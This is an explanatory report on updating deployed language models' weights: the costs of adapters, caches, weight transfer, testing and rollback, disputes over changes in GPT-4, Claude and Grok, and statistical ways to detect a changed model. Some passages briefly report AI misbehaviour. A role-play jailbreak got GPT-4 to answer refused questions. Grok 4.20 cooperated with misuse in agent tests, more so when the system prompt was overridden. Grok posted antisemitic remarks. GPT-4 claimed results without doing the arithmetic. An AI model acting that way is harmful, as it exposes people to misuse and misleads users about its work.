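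At one byte per weight, a model of this size fills one terabyte, and a million users with a copy each would need a million terabytes. To estimate the size of an adapter, suppose the model has 60 layers, each with four attention tables of 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns. Take a rank of 16, the median among 7,051 public adapters that Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined. The adapter adds

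16 × (7,168 + 7,168) = 229,376 weights

to each table, or about 55 million in all. But most of the model's weights are in its experts. Suppose each layer has 384 of them, with three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 per expert, which brings the model to about a trillion weights. An adapter that covers the experts too has 10.2 billion weights.

| Design | Extra storage per user | Total for a million users |
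|---|---|---|
| One shared model | None | 1 terabyte |
| Adapter for attention only | 55 megabytes | 56 terabytes |
| Adapter for attention and experts | 10.2 gigabytes | About 10,200 terabytes |
| Full copy | 1 terabyte | 1,000,000 terabytes |

Adapter sizes vary widely between models. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rank-64 adapter for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights takes up 0.21 gigabytes, while one for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights and 128 experts takes up 6.18 gigabytes, about a tenth of the model's size.

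Storage is cheap compared with the memory on the chips that run the model. With 96 gigabytes per chip, a full copy needs at least 11 chips. If 1 percent of the million users are active at once, private copies would occupy 110,000 chips. A shared model that serves 100 people per copy would need 1,100. (Both figures leave out the memory for the conversations themselves.)

### Why sharing weights makes serving cheap

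When a chip generates text for one person, it spends most of its time reading weights from memory, not calculating with them. Batching lets the chip use the same weights to produce the next token for many other people with little extra delay. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) found that the output of a model with 7 billion weights running on one chip rose almost in proportion to the number of texts in the batch, up to 128.

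A private copy of the model wastes nearly all of this capacity, because one person rarely has more than a few requests running at once. But a customer who sets a hundred agents to work on one problem could fill a batch alone, so it might make sense to update a full copy of the model just for them.

Adapters can keep most of the benefit of batching if the operator doesn't add them into the main weights. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) calculates Wx for the whole batch together and then adds each user's correction, BAx. The paper tests this on one chip, using a Llama model with 7 billion weights and rank-8 adapters.

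| Number of adapters | Requests per second, S-LoRA | Requests per second, separate merged copies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory |

Increasing the number of adapters from 5 to 2,000 reduced speed by only about 5 percent, because the chip needs to hold only the adapters for the current batch. The rest stay in the server's ordinary memory, and the system loads them shortly before it needs them.

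This works less well when the adapters are large. Chen and colleagues served 256 adapters of 1.69 gigabytes each on four two-chip servers. When only a small share of the adapters fitted on the chips, the slowest 5 percent of requests waited up to hundreds of seconds for their first token, while the target was a quarter of a second. When the researchers moved the adapters to a separate server shared by all copies of the model, the system could handle about three times as many requests within its time limits.

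Published tests are still far smaller than a service with a million users. Among the 62 serving systems that Kliukovkin compared, the median main experiment used 20 adapters, and only ten systems reported any test with 1,000 or more. Personal adapters may also be harder to serve than the public ones in that study, because each has only one user. The most popular 1 percent of the public adapters received 30 percent of downloads, and an operator can keep such popular adapters loaded all day.

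### What happens to open conversations

The KV cache stores attention's keys and values for the conversation so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them before each new token. A weight update makes the cache stale because the new weights would produce different keys and values for the same text.

After each update, the safe option is to recompute the cache for every open conversation. With 10,000 conversations of 20,000 tokens each, that means processing 200 million tokens. Per-user adapters cause a similar problem even without updates, because a cache computed with one adapter is generally invalid with another. A company can normally process a long system prompt once and reuse the result for all users, but with personal adapters it has to process the prompt separately for each user.

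Continuing with the stale cache takes less computation than recalculating it. In PipelineRL, the servers pause in the middle of an answer, load new weights and continue generating. Piché and colleagues found that keeping the old cache, rather than recalculating it after each update, moved the model's predictions only slightly further from those of the newest weights. The method made training about twice as fast as a conventional set-up on 128 chips. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes the same technique and reports a speed-up of up to four times with no loss of accuracy.

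Both results come from training runs, in which each update is small. The cache comparison used texts of up to 2,048 tokens and at most 32 updates, while a customer may return to a long conversation after weeks of updates. If the weights change mid-answer, no single checkpoint produced the whole answer, which makes a bad answer harder to investigate. Kuaishou avoids this in its recommenders by letting requests finish before it switches versions.

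### Seconds to move a trillion weights

Developers have worked hard to move weights quickly, because reinforcement learning requires a transfer after almost every training step. Moonshot wrote Checkpoint Engine, a program that updates Kimi K2 across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds.

The simplest fast method broadcasts the whole model to every chip, and each chip keeps its own part and discards the rest. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a direct method that sends each chip only the part it needs. Hao, Hegde and colleagues use a similar approach in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* (2026). They moved 7.9 terabytes to fill four copies of Kimi K2, stored at two bytes per weight.

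| Test with Kimi K2 | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Loading from disk | Several minutes |
| LMSYS | Broadcast | 53 seconds |
| *Checkpoint Engine*, 256 chips | Broadcast | 16 seconds |
| Hao and colleagues, 384 chips | Direct | 7.5 seconds |
| LMSYS | Direct | 7.2 seconds |

The tests used different hardware, so the table is not a fair race between the programs.

After every training step, each of Cursor's machines compares its new weights with the last ones it sent and uploads only the difference, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. For a model with a trillion weights, the differences compress to "a handful of gigabytes", under 1 percent of the full size. Clusters in the United States and Europe then download them from ordinary cloud storage and rebuild the model. The report doesn't give a transfer time.

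All these systems were built for training, where the servers run the model on practice problems. Sending weights to servers that handle paying customers' requests takes more care, but the amount of data is the same. Even a 20-second transfer takes up only about 0.1 percent of Cursor's five-hour cycle, so faster transfers would hardly shorten it.

### Forgetting, and learning from noisy feedback

Catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, happens because the same weights contribute to many abilities, and training on new examples doesn't penalize changes that damage the old ones. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a model trained with SDFT, a method meant to keep it close to its previous version, still lost about half its score on Wikipedia facts that had not changed.

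A developer can mix old examples into the new training data, but if old examples make up half of each batch, the developer has to process twice as much data to train the model on the same new material. Another method reduces the effect of examples that contradict something the model is confident about. *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (O'Neill and Partridge, 2026) objects that some confident beliefs need to change, such as who the president of the United States is.

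Feedback from users is also noisy, so a model needs a lot of it to learn anything subtle. Suppose people like 50 percent of answers in one style and 51 percent of those in another. It takes roughly 20,000 ratings of each style to distinguish that difference from chance. A popular chatbot could collect that many quickly, but a person who rates 20 answers a day would need more than five years. If the gap were 10 percentage points, 200 ratings of each style would be enough. A personal adapter can therefore learn strong preferences from ratings, but probably not slight ones.

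Simulated training reduces the noise by trying each problem many times, which takes a lot of computation. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) trained a model with 235 billion weights on batches of 32 coding problems, with 16 attempts at each. To avoid waiting for the slowest attempts, the system started more than it needed and discarded 60 percent of them. The training chips were still idle 30 percent of the time. In a run with another model, 55 percent of the problems were so easy that every attempt succeeded. Those problems did not improve the model, because the method relies on differences between attempts. Live training needs no extra computation to generate practice answers, because it uses those the company has already generated for its customers.

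A single update can also make a model worse for its users. In the run with 16 attempts per problem, the number of problems the model failed every time jumped after the first training step, and performance recovered slowly.

### Testing and undoing updates

Cursor hasn't published how long its test suites take, but they have to fit within the five-hour cycle. Automated tests can be this quick because many can run at once. During Composer 2's training, the system borrowed chips for each checkpoint Cursor wanted to test, copied the weights to them and ran the tasks in the same software that customers use. Cursor repeated the tests several times to average out chance differences.

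A full safety evaluation before release takes longer because much of it depends on people, including outside testers. Live trials can't be rushed either. Kuaishou's trials run for seven days, and a five-hour update cycle produces 33 new checkpoints in that time. If a safety evaluation took two weeks, the company would have 67 newer checkpoints by the end. It could fully evaluate an occasional checkpoint and run only automated tests on those in between, but users would then spend most of their time with versions that no outside expert had examined.

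Personal adapters multiply the amount of testing needed. If a million adapters changed every day and each needed an hour of tests on one server, testing them would take about 42,000 servers running day and night. A company would more likely test a sample, or limit how much an adapter can change the model's behaviour.

Storing old versions of a shared model costs little. A month of checkpoints saved every five hours takes up 144 terabytes, even without Cursor's compression. Safely restoring an old version can take much longer than copying its weights. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took 24 hours. A company that rolls back a model also has to keep the faulty version's conversations from distorting the next round of training.

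Updating a shared model is harder if customers have their own adapters, because the company may have to retrain every adapter after a large update. At ten minutes per adapter on one chip, retraining a million adapters would take 19 years of chip time. A company that sells personal adapters therefore has a strong reason to delay updating its shared model for as long as possible.

### Does a general model cost more to update?

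O'Neill and Partridge argue that "the cost of continual learning scales with generality". They work at Baseten, which is building infrastructure for running thousands of specialised models, so the company would benefit if they were right.

One argument, which draws on the researcher Beren Millidge, is that an update can disrupt the internal signals that parts of a network exchange. Suppose one part produces a certain signal for danger and another has learned to respond to it. If an update changes the signal, the second part stops responding, even though nothing in it has changed. A model that handles medicine, tax law and Mandarin has far more of these connections to break than one that handles only insurance claims. Developers could freeze the signals and let the parts learn around them, but this would limit what the model could learn later.

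O'Neill and Partridge consider continual learning for narrow tasks "essentially solved", because a company can collect data and retrain whenever the task changes. An AI employee is harder to build because nobody can list all its duties in advance, and it may be given an instruction only once. O'Neill and Partridge expect thousands and eventually millions of specialised models, with another model routing each request to one of them.

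The costs of testing support their view, because a company can list what a claims model must still do after an update, but no one can write such a list for ChatGPT. No measurements support their stronger claim that the cost grows faster than the range of subjects. Splitting a model up also has a drawback, because what it learns in one subject often helps in another. And OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a very general model, every couple of months, which shows that such updates are possible, though the failure in April 2025 shows that they are risky.

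Cursor updates all the weights of its Composer model, but Composer only has to be good at programming. Systems that learn about individual users will probably use adapters first, because adapters change a small fraction of the weights and let users share the rest.

Several technical barriers to updating a large model while it serves users are already gone. Serving many adapters at once required special research software in 2023, but vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, now includes this feature. Updating weights in the middle of an answer has become standard in open-source reinforcement learning. Training an adapter for a very large model no longer takes long either. LMSYS (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on the same chips that generated the model's answers. In 12 hours, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition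 rose from 43.3 to 76.7 percent. However, mathematics problems are much easier to learn from than users' reactions because a computer can check the answers.

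## Disputed changes in Grok, Claude and GPT-4

When a chatbot starts answering differently, users often suspect the company has retrained it or replaced it with a cheaper model. They usually can't tell from the answers, because an edited prompt, a new default setting or a software fault can have the same effect. Disputes over GPT-4, Claude and Grok show how easily people mistake one of these causes for another.

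### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the first half of 2023, many people became convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was getting worse. OpenAI denied degrading it. That July, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, with results that seemed to confirm the decline. They had asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers, such as 17077, was prime. The March version answered 97.6 percent correctly, and the June version 2.4 percent. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent.

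Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could score 100 percent by always answering yes. They ran the test again with 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. None had a factor below 30, so checking the last digit wouldn't help. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. Neither version was doing the arithmetic. The March version would list the possible divisors, skip the divisions and answer that the number was prime.

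Suppose a model ignores the number and answers "prime" with probability q. Its accuracy on a test made up only of primes is q. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, its accuracy is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½

whatever the value of q.

| GPT-4 version | Says "prime" | Score on primes only | Score on an even mix, if it is guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 50% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 50% |

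The model's default answer had changed, but there was no sign that it had lost any mathematical ability.

The coding results had a similar flaw. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as submitted fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Chen and colleagues had asked for code only, so the model did fail to follow instructions. But Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

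Other differences were less open to dispute. GPT-4 directly answered 21 of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5 in June. With a role-play prompt designed to defeat its refusals, it answered 78 in March and 31 in June. On a set of visual puzzles, however, the two versions gave identical answers more than 90 percent of the time, so someone who tested only the puzzles might have concluded that little had changed.

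Narayanan and Kapoor explain the pattern by distinguishing capability from behaviour. Pretraining gives a model most of its abilities, and later fine-tuning affects which of them it displays. This distinction was clearer in 2023, because developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach new skills. It still explains why a model can fail a test it has the ability to pass. Narayanan and Kapoor add that an update can break a business's software even if the model keeps its abilities.

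Chen and colleagues compared separate March and June snapshots that OpenAI openly offered side by side, so their study was not evidence of a secret change. To find one, they would have had to put the same questions to a single snapshot on different dates. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Zaharia confirmed the paper did not allege deliberate degradation.

### What Anthropic promises about Claude

Suspected changes in Claude can be tested against an explicit promise from Anthropic, which writes in its developer documentation that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". On a page from October 2025, Anthropic made a similar promise about dated snapshots and added that snapshots with the same date were identical on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

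The model name "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, and Anthropic typically moves its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of release. "claude-sonnet-4-6" looks similar but refers to one fixed snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model IDs with that generation. A developer who doesn't know the difference could suspect a weight update where the company has ruled one out, or overlook one where it is possible.

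Anthropic's promise also doesn't cover everything that determines an answer. It excludes the serving software, and an app such as Claude Code adds its own prompts and settings. These other parts of the system caused two long episodes of user complaints, in 2025 and 2026.

### Three faults in the summer of 2025

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Some suspected that Anthropic was saving money by lowering quality at busy times. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) denied this and blamed three bugs in the serving system:

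- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs.
- A misconfiguration on some servers raised the probability of tokens that hardly ever belong in an answer, so a reply in English might suddenly include Thai or Chinese characters.
- A fault in the software that picks each token sometimes dropped the most probable one from consideration.

None of these bugs required a change to the weights. The token-picking fault is a clear example, because the model could calculate the right probabilities and the software would still choose a worse token.

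The routing error began on 5 August and initially affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. A change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers then made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent. If each request was affected independently, a tester who sent 20 requests would have had an 85 percent chance of seeing no errors at the 0.8 percent rate, but only a 3 percent chance at the 16 percent rate.

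The faults weren't independent, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. Some people therefore got bad answers repeatedly while others had no trouble. If Ines complained, a colleague who tried the same question might well have told her that Claude was fine.

Anthropic took weeks to find the cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long. Its usual evaluations missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The three faults overlapped, so the complaints didn't fit any single explanation. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, noted that an earlier serving bug had affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

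InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) highlighted the difficulty of running one service on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. Each platform has its own software, but the same weights have to produce equivalent answers on all three.

Outsiders can't confirm the cause Anthropic gave, but the symptoms support it. Retraining should have affected everyone who used the snapshot, but the problems appeared in only a varying share of requests. An A/B test of new weights could also have affected only some users, but it would not easily explain the stray Thai characters.

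### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

A second wave of complaints, in March and April 2026, concerned Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced these complaints to three changes to the product around the model.

| Dates in 2026 | What changed | Effect | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | The default thinking effort went from high to medium | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
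| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 to 20 April | The system prompt limited the length of messages | Worse code | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default thinking effort from high because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. It explained the change in a message inside the product. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default.

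The deletion bug came from an attempt to save money. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, but it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn. The model therefore continued its task without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users could easily have mistaken this for a less capable model.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic then made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. The company says users made the fixes possible by sending specific, reproducible examples.

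The prompt change is the most instructive of the three because it coincided with a change of weights. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April and added the length limits to Claude Code's prompt the same day. Anyone who switched models that day got both changes at once and might reasonably have blamed the weights for any decline. Anthropic's engineers separated the two causes by removing lines from the prompt one at a time. On one evaluation, the length limits lowered the scores of both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 by 3 percent. The weights of Opus 4.6 hadn't changed, so the prompt must have caused its decline. Weeks of internal testing with a narrower set of evaluations had shown no problem.

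InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each of the three changes reached a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms. None of the changes affected people who called the models directly through the API, so a developer who ran the same task in Claude Code and through the API could have learned that the fault was in the product, even without knowing what it was.

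### Three times a prompt changed Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI has had more public trouble with system prompts than most developers. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. The evidence was unusually good because users could get Grok to display the instruction.

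On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X, the social network that xAI owns. The company said someone had made an unauthorised change to the Grok account's prompt. It promised stricter reviews and began publishing its system prompts, so outsiders could compare versions.

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Adolf Hitler. A few days later, xAI said that a software update had put old instructions back into the Grok account's prompt for about 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the post it was answering. The company said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. An earlier xAI statement, made the day after the posts and quoted in CBS News' *Musk unveils Grok 4 update*, sounds more like a description of training on feedback. It said that X's millions of users let the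 company "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved".

The July incident shows how loosely a company may use the phrase "update the model". The bad instructions set off the behaviour, but Grok's weights may also have contributed. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and how readily a model complies depends on its training, so a model with different weights might have resisted the instructions.

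Tests of a later Grok suggest how much a system prompt can affect a model's behavior. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model cooperated with misuse in 18 percent of its agent tests, and in 32 percent when testers also overrode the system prompt. For Grok 4, both figures were 16 percent. xAI says Grok 4.20 is more vulnerable because it follows system prompts better. A mistaken instruction may therefore do more harm in a newer model than in an older one.

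Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, the day after the antisemitic posts. Users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its opinion on divisive subjects. This time the weights were new, but xAI responded by changing the prompt. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, the company had not published a model card, so outsiders had little information about the training to help them judge the cause.

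### Did Grok 4.20 learn from its users every week?

When Grok 4.20 entered public beta in February 2026, Musk announced that it would improve every week from use. If he meant that xAI would train the weights on users' feedback each week, Grok's update schedule would be closer to that of Cursor's Composer than to GPT-4o's.

The claim grew as others repeated it. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post from a shop that sells Tesla accessories, described a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that continuously updates the model from real-world use. The post lists three sources, all messages on X from 18 and 19 March. In the one about upgrades, Musk wrote that major improvements were still arriving every week, which could mean new weights but could equally mean better prompts, search tools or bug fixes. Basenor also wrote that Grok 4.20 had no confirmed launch date for developers, although xAI's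 notes list it as live on 10 March.

Those notes are now called SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026), after the company's latest name. Together with reports on the two betas, they give these dates for Grok's main models:

| Date in 2026 | Release | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Grok 4.20, public beta | – |
| 3 March | Grok 4.20, Beta 2 | 14 |
| 10 March | Grok 4.20 for developers | 7 |
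| 8 July | Grok 4.5 | 120 |
| 12 August | Grok 4.6 | 35 |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | 40 |

According to LatestLY, an Indian news site, Beta 2 followed instructions better, made fewer false claims, and handled scientific notation and images more reliably. The better instruction-following may well have come from new weights, but ordinary post-training could also produce it. The developer notes list no weekly updates to Grok 4.20 after 10 March, though the company kept adding entries about new voices, price tracking and changes to file storage.

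The xAI system card is dated 7 April, seven weeks after the beta began, when a weekly training loop should have been well under way. It describes a conventional sequence of pretraining, further training on particular skills, and post-training with "human and synthetic reward signals". The human signals could have come from users or from paid raters. xAI also used some production data, presumably from real conversations, to teach the model what to refuse. So users' data probably affected Grok 4.20's weights, but the card doesn't say that this happened weekly or continued after release.

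The card also reports most of its test results for "the final deployed checkpoint". The word "final" makes little sense for a model whose weights change every week, unless xAI meant the latest checkpoint at the time.

Model names also suggest that Grok 4.20 was not retrained weekly. Developers reach it under IDs that include "0309", apparently for 9 March. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026), which tracks changes to xAI's documentation, recorded those IDs there on 6 July, 17 weeks later. Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* lists an ID with the same date. Weekly training would have produced about 17 newer versions by then, but none appears in the developer notes.

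This evidence is strongest for the API. xAI could have kept the developers' snapshot fixed while it updated the version in its consumer apps, and the developer notes might not mention it. Musk's claim is also technically plausible, since Cursor was already updating Composer every five hours. But nothing published shows that xAI used feedback to update Grok 4.20's weights every week. The documents are consistent with two betas followed by ordinary releases. Axios also described Grok 4.5 as a new model trained alongside Cursor, not as the result of months of weekly learning.

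### Telling the causes apart

Providers sometimes replace the weights behind a model name and announce it. Since 2 November 2026, SpaceXSI has sent requests for one of its older image models to a newer model at a lower price. Customers don't have to change their code, so they may notice only that the pictures look different. Some receive the new model's name in the response, which is much better evidence of the change than the pictures.

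The speed of a repair is a poorer clue to whether the weights changed. Companies can reverse a prompt change within minutes, but they can also restore earlier weights quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. The most useful tests vary only one suspected cause. They require prompts and answers saved from before the change, and enough repetitions for statistical monitoring to account for chance.

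| Cause | Typical symptom | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced test | A dramatic fall on one narrow task | The fall disappears when the test includes questions with the opposite answer |
| New snapshot | Length, format and refusals change together on one date | The old snapshot, if still available, gives the old answers to the same prompts |
| Changed system prompt | The same topic, tone or length limit appears in unrelated answers | The published prompt has changed, or the same snapshot behaves normally through the API |
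| Changed default setting | Faster but shallower answers | Restoring the old setting restores the old behaviour |
| Fault in handling the conversation | Forgetfulness in long or resumed sessions | The model does the same task well when it receives the full history |
| Serving fault | Stray characters or bad answers for some users at some times | The same snapshot works on another server or cloud platform |
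| Training on users' feedback | A gradual shift towards whatever users reward | Dated checkpoints, with records of the feedback used to train each one |

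## Detecting a changed model from its answers alone

Suppose a law firm uses a pinned model snapshot to summarise contracts, and checked several hundred of its summaries by hand in March. In June the firm wants to know whether the provider is still running the same model. It can't inspect the weights, so it has to judge from the model's answers. These vary even when the model stays the same, so the firm needs to collect many answers in both months and test statistically whether the two sets come from the same distribution.

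### Why an unchanged model varies

Most of the variation is deliberate. Before choosing a token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every candidate. The serving software converts each logit z into a probability, using a setting called the temperature, T:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

It then picks a token at random according to these probabilities. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks the token with the highest logit almost every time.

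Even at a temperature of zero, a model's answers can vary, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A language model adds up billions of numbers, and the order of the additions can depend on how many other people are using the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that servers process requests in batches, whose size affects how the chip groups its sums. Willison (2025) quotes research from the company Thinking Machines identifying this changing load as the main reason identical requests get different results. A provider may also send two identical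 requests to different types of chip.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested whether the reference model and the model behind the API produce the same distribution of answers. They collected an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both models, with up to 50 tokens per answer, and counted how often two answers to the same prompt had the same token in the same position. If the distributions are the same, an answer from one model should match an answer from the other about as often as two answers from the same model match.

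With its false alarm rate set at 5 percent, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance in simulations of detecting a real change, such as quantization or a hidden watermark. It could also detect further training on computer code, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia, because that training had slightly changed how the model wrote about other subjects.

The researchers then tested 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, counting each company's service for each model as one endpoint. Because Meta publishes Llama's weights, the researchers could produce the reference answers themselves. Eleven endpoints gave answers from a different distribution than the reference answers. A closed model has no public reference copy, so outsiders can only compare its current answers with its earlier ones.

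*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared features such as sentiment and range of vocabulary instead of individual tokens. The method could tell different models apart, but it was tested on thousands of reviews, news stories and tweets generated by each one, which would be expensive to produce every hour. An earlier monitoring project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

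### One letter in, one token out

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method that uses logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. Some APIs return the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens along with each answer. These show how probable each of those tokens was, while the answer alone shows only which token was chosen.

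The tester sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the logprobs. This arbitrary prompt works because most changes to a model, such as further training or quantization, affect nearly all the weights and so slightly alter its response to almost any prompt. Across 16 prompts of different lengths, the longest were only about one percentage point better at detecting changes than the shortest.

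The logprobs fluctuate from one request to the next, so the tester collects several readings before and after a suspected change and averages them for each token. The test statistic is the average size of the difference:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ is the average logprob of token i before, b̄ᵢ is its average after, and n is the number of tokens. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the tester gives it the lowest logprob on that list, because its true value can't be higher.

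Here is an example with two tokens and four readings on each side, using invented numbers.

| Possible first token | Readings before | Average | Readings after | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.62, −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "It" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.04, −1.06, −1.02, −1.04 | −1.04 | 0.16 |

The statistic is (0.10 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.13. The probability of "Hello" has fallen from about 61 to 55 percent, and that of "It" has risen from 30 to 35 percent. A reader would need hundreds of the model's replies to be confident of such a shift.

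A permutation test checks whether the 0.13 could be due to chance. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often produce a difference just as large. There are 70 ways to split the eight responses into two groups of four. Only two, the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped, give a statistic of at least 0.13. The p-value is the share of splits at least as extreme as the real one, which is 2/70, or 2.9 percent. This is below the usual 5 percent threshold, so the tester concludes that something has changed. With ten responses on each side there are 184,756 splits, so the tester checks only a random sample.

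### How small a change it can detect

To compare detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some versions are trained further for 1 to 512 steps, with or without LoRA, while others have some weights set to zero or random noise added. The researchers altered five open models with up to 8 billion weights and mixed the test prompts with other traffic to imitate a busy server.

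The performance measure, AUC, is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. The costs are for sampling every prompt once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token after "x" | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
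| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Answers of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

Logprob tracking costs about a thousandth as much as model equality testing. Its overall lead over the algebra test is less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap, but it was clearly better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1 percent of a model's weights, while the algebra test needed about 6 percent to be removed and model equality testing needed half the weights to be removed.

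Logprob tracking could also detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. The conversations came from real exchanges with GPT-4, so their style was close to what these models already produced.

LoRA changes were harder for every method to detect because they were so small. The researchers measured each change by its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. In a model with half a billion weights, one LoRA step made a change about 3,000 times smaller than one ordinary step did. It took 256 LoRA steps to move the weights about as far as one ordinary step.

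The reason is the adapter's low rank, 8 in this experiment. At best, an adapter can reproduce the largest components of the full update and must leave out the rest. TinyChange also used the same learning rate for both kinds of training. Developers often use a higher rate for adapters, so a real adapter may be easier to detect than these results suggest.

### Four months of hourly readings

Chauvin and colleagues also sampled 189 real endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They couldn't know when a provider had changed something, so they set a strict rule to avoid false alarms. At each hour, they compared the previous 24 readings with the next 24. They reported a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

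A statistic of 1.0 means that token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The field study would not have reported the change of 0.13 in the worked example, so it was far less sensitive than the method had been in the laboratory.

Even so, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Providers | Endpoints | Combined tracking time | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
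| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 years | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 years | 1 |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 4 | 1.6 years | 2 |
| Seven others, including Chutes, Nebius and Fireworks | 152 | 31.5 years | 34 |

Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints in the study served such models. Changes were also less frequent at OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which together had about 0.3 per endpoint per year, compared with about 1.1 for the seven other providers. Publishing a model's weights doesn't oblige a hosting company to run them at full precision or keep its software the same, so an open model may be less stable than customers expect.

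The result for OpenAI fits its description of dated snapshots as fixed, but it rules out only large changes in the models the researchers tracked. The single xAI change affected Grok 4 and happened sometime between July and October 2025. One of Azure's changes affected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, so the same model can behave differently depending on which company serves it.

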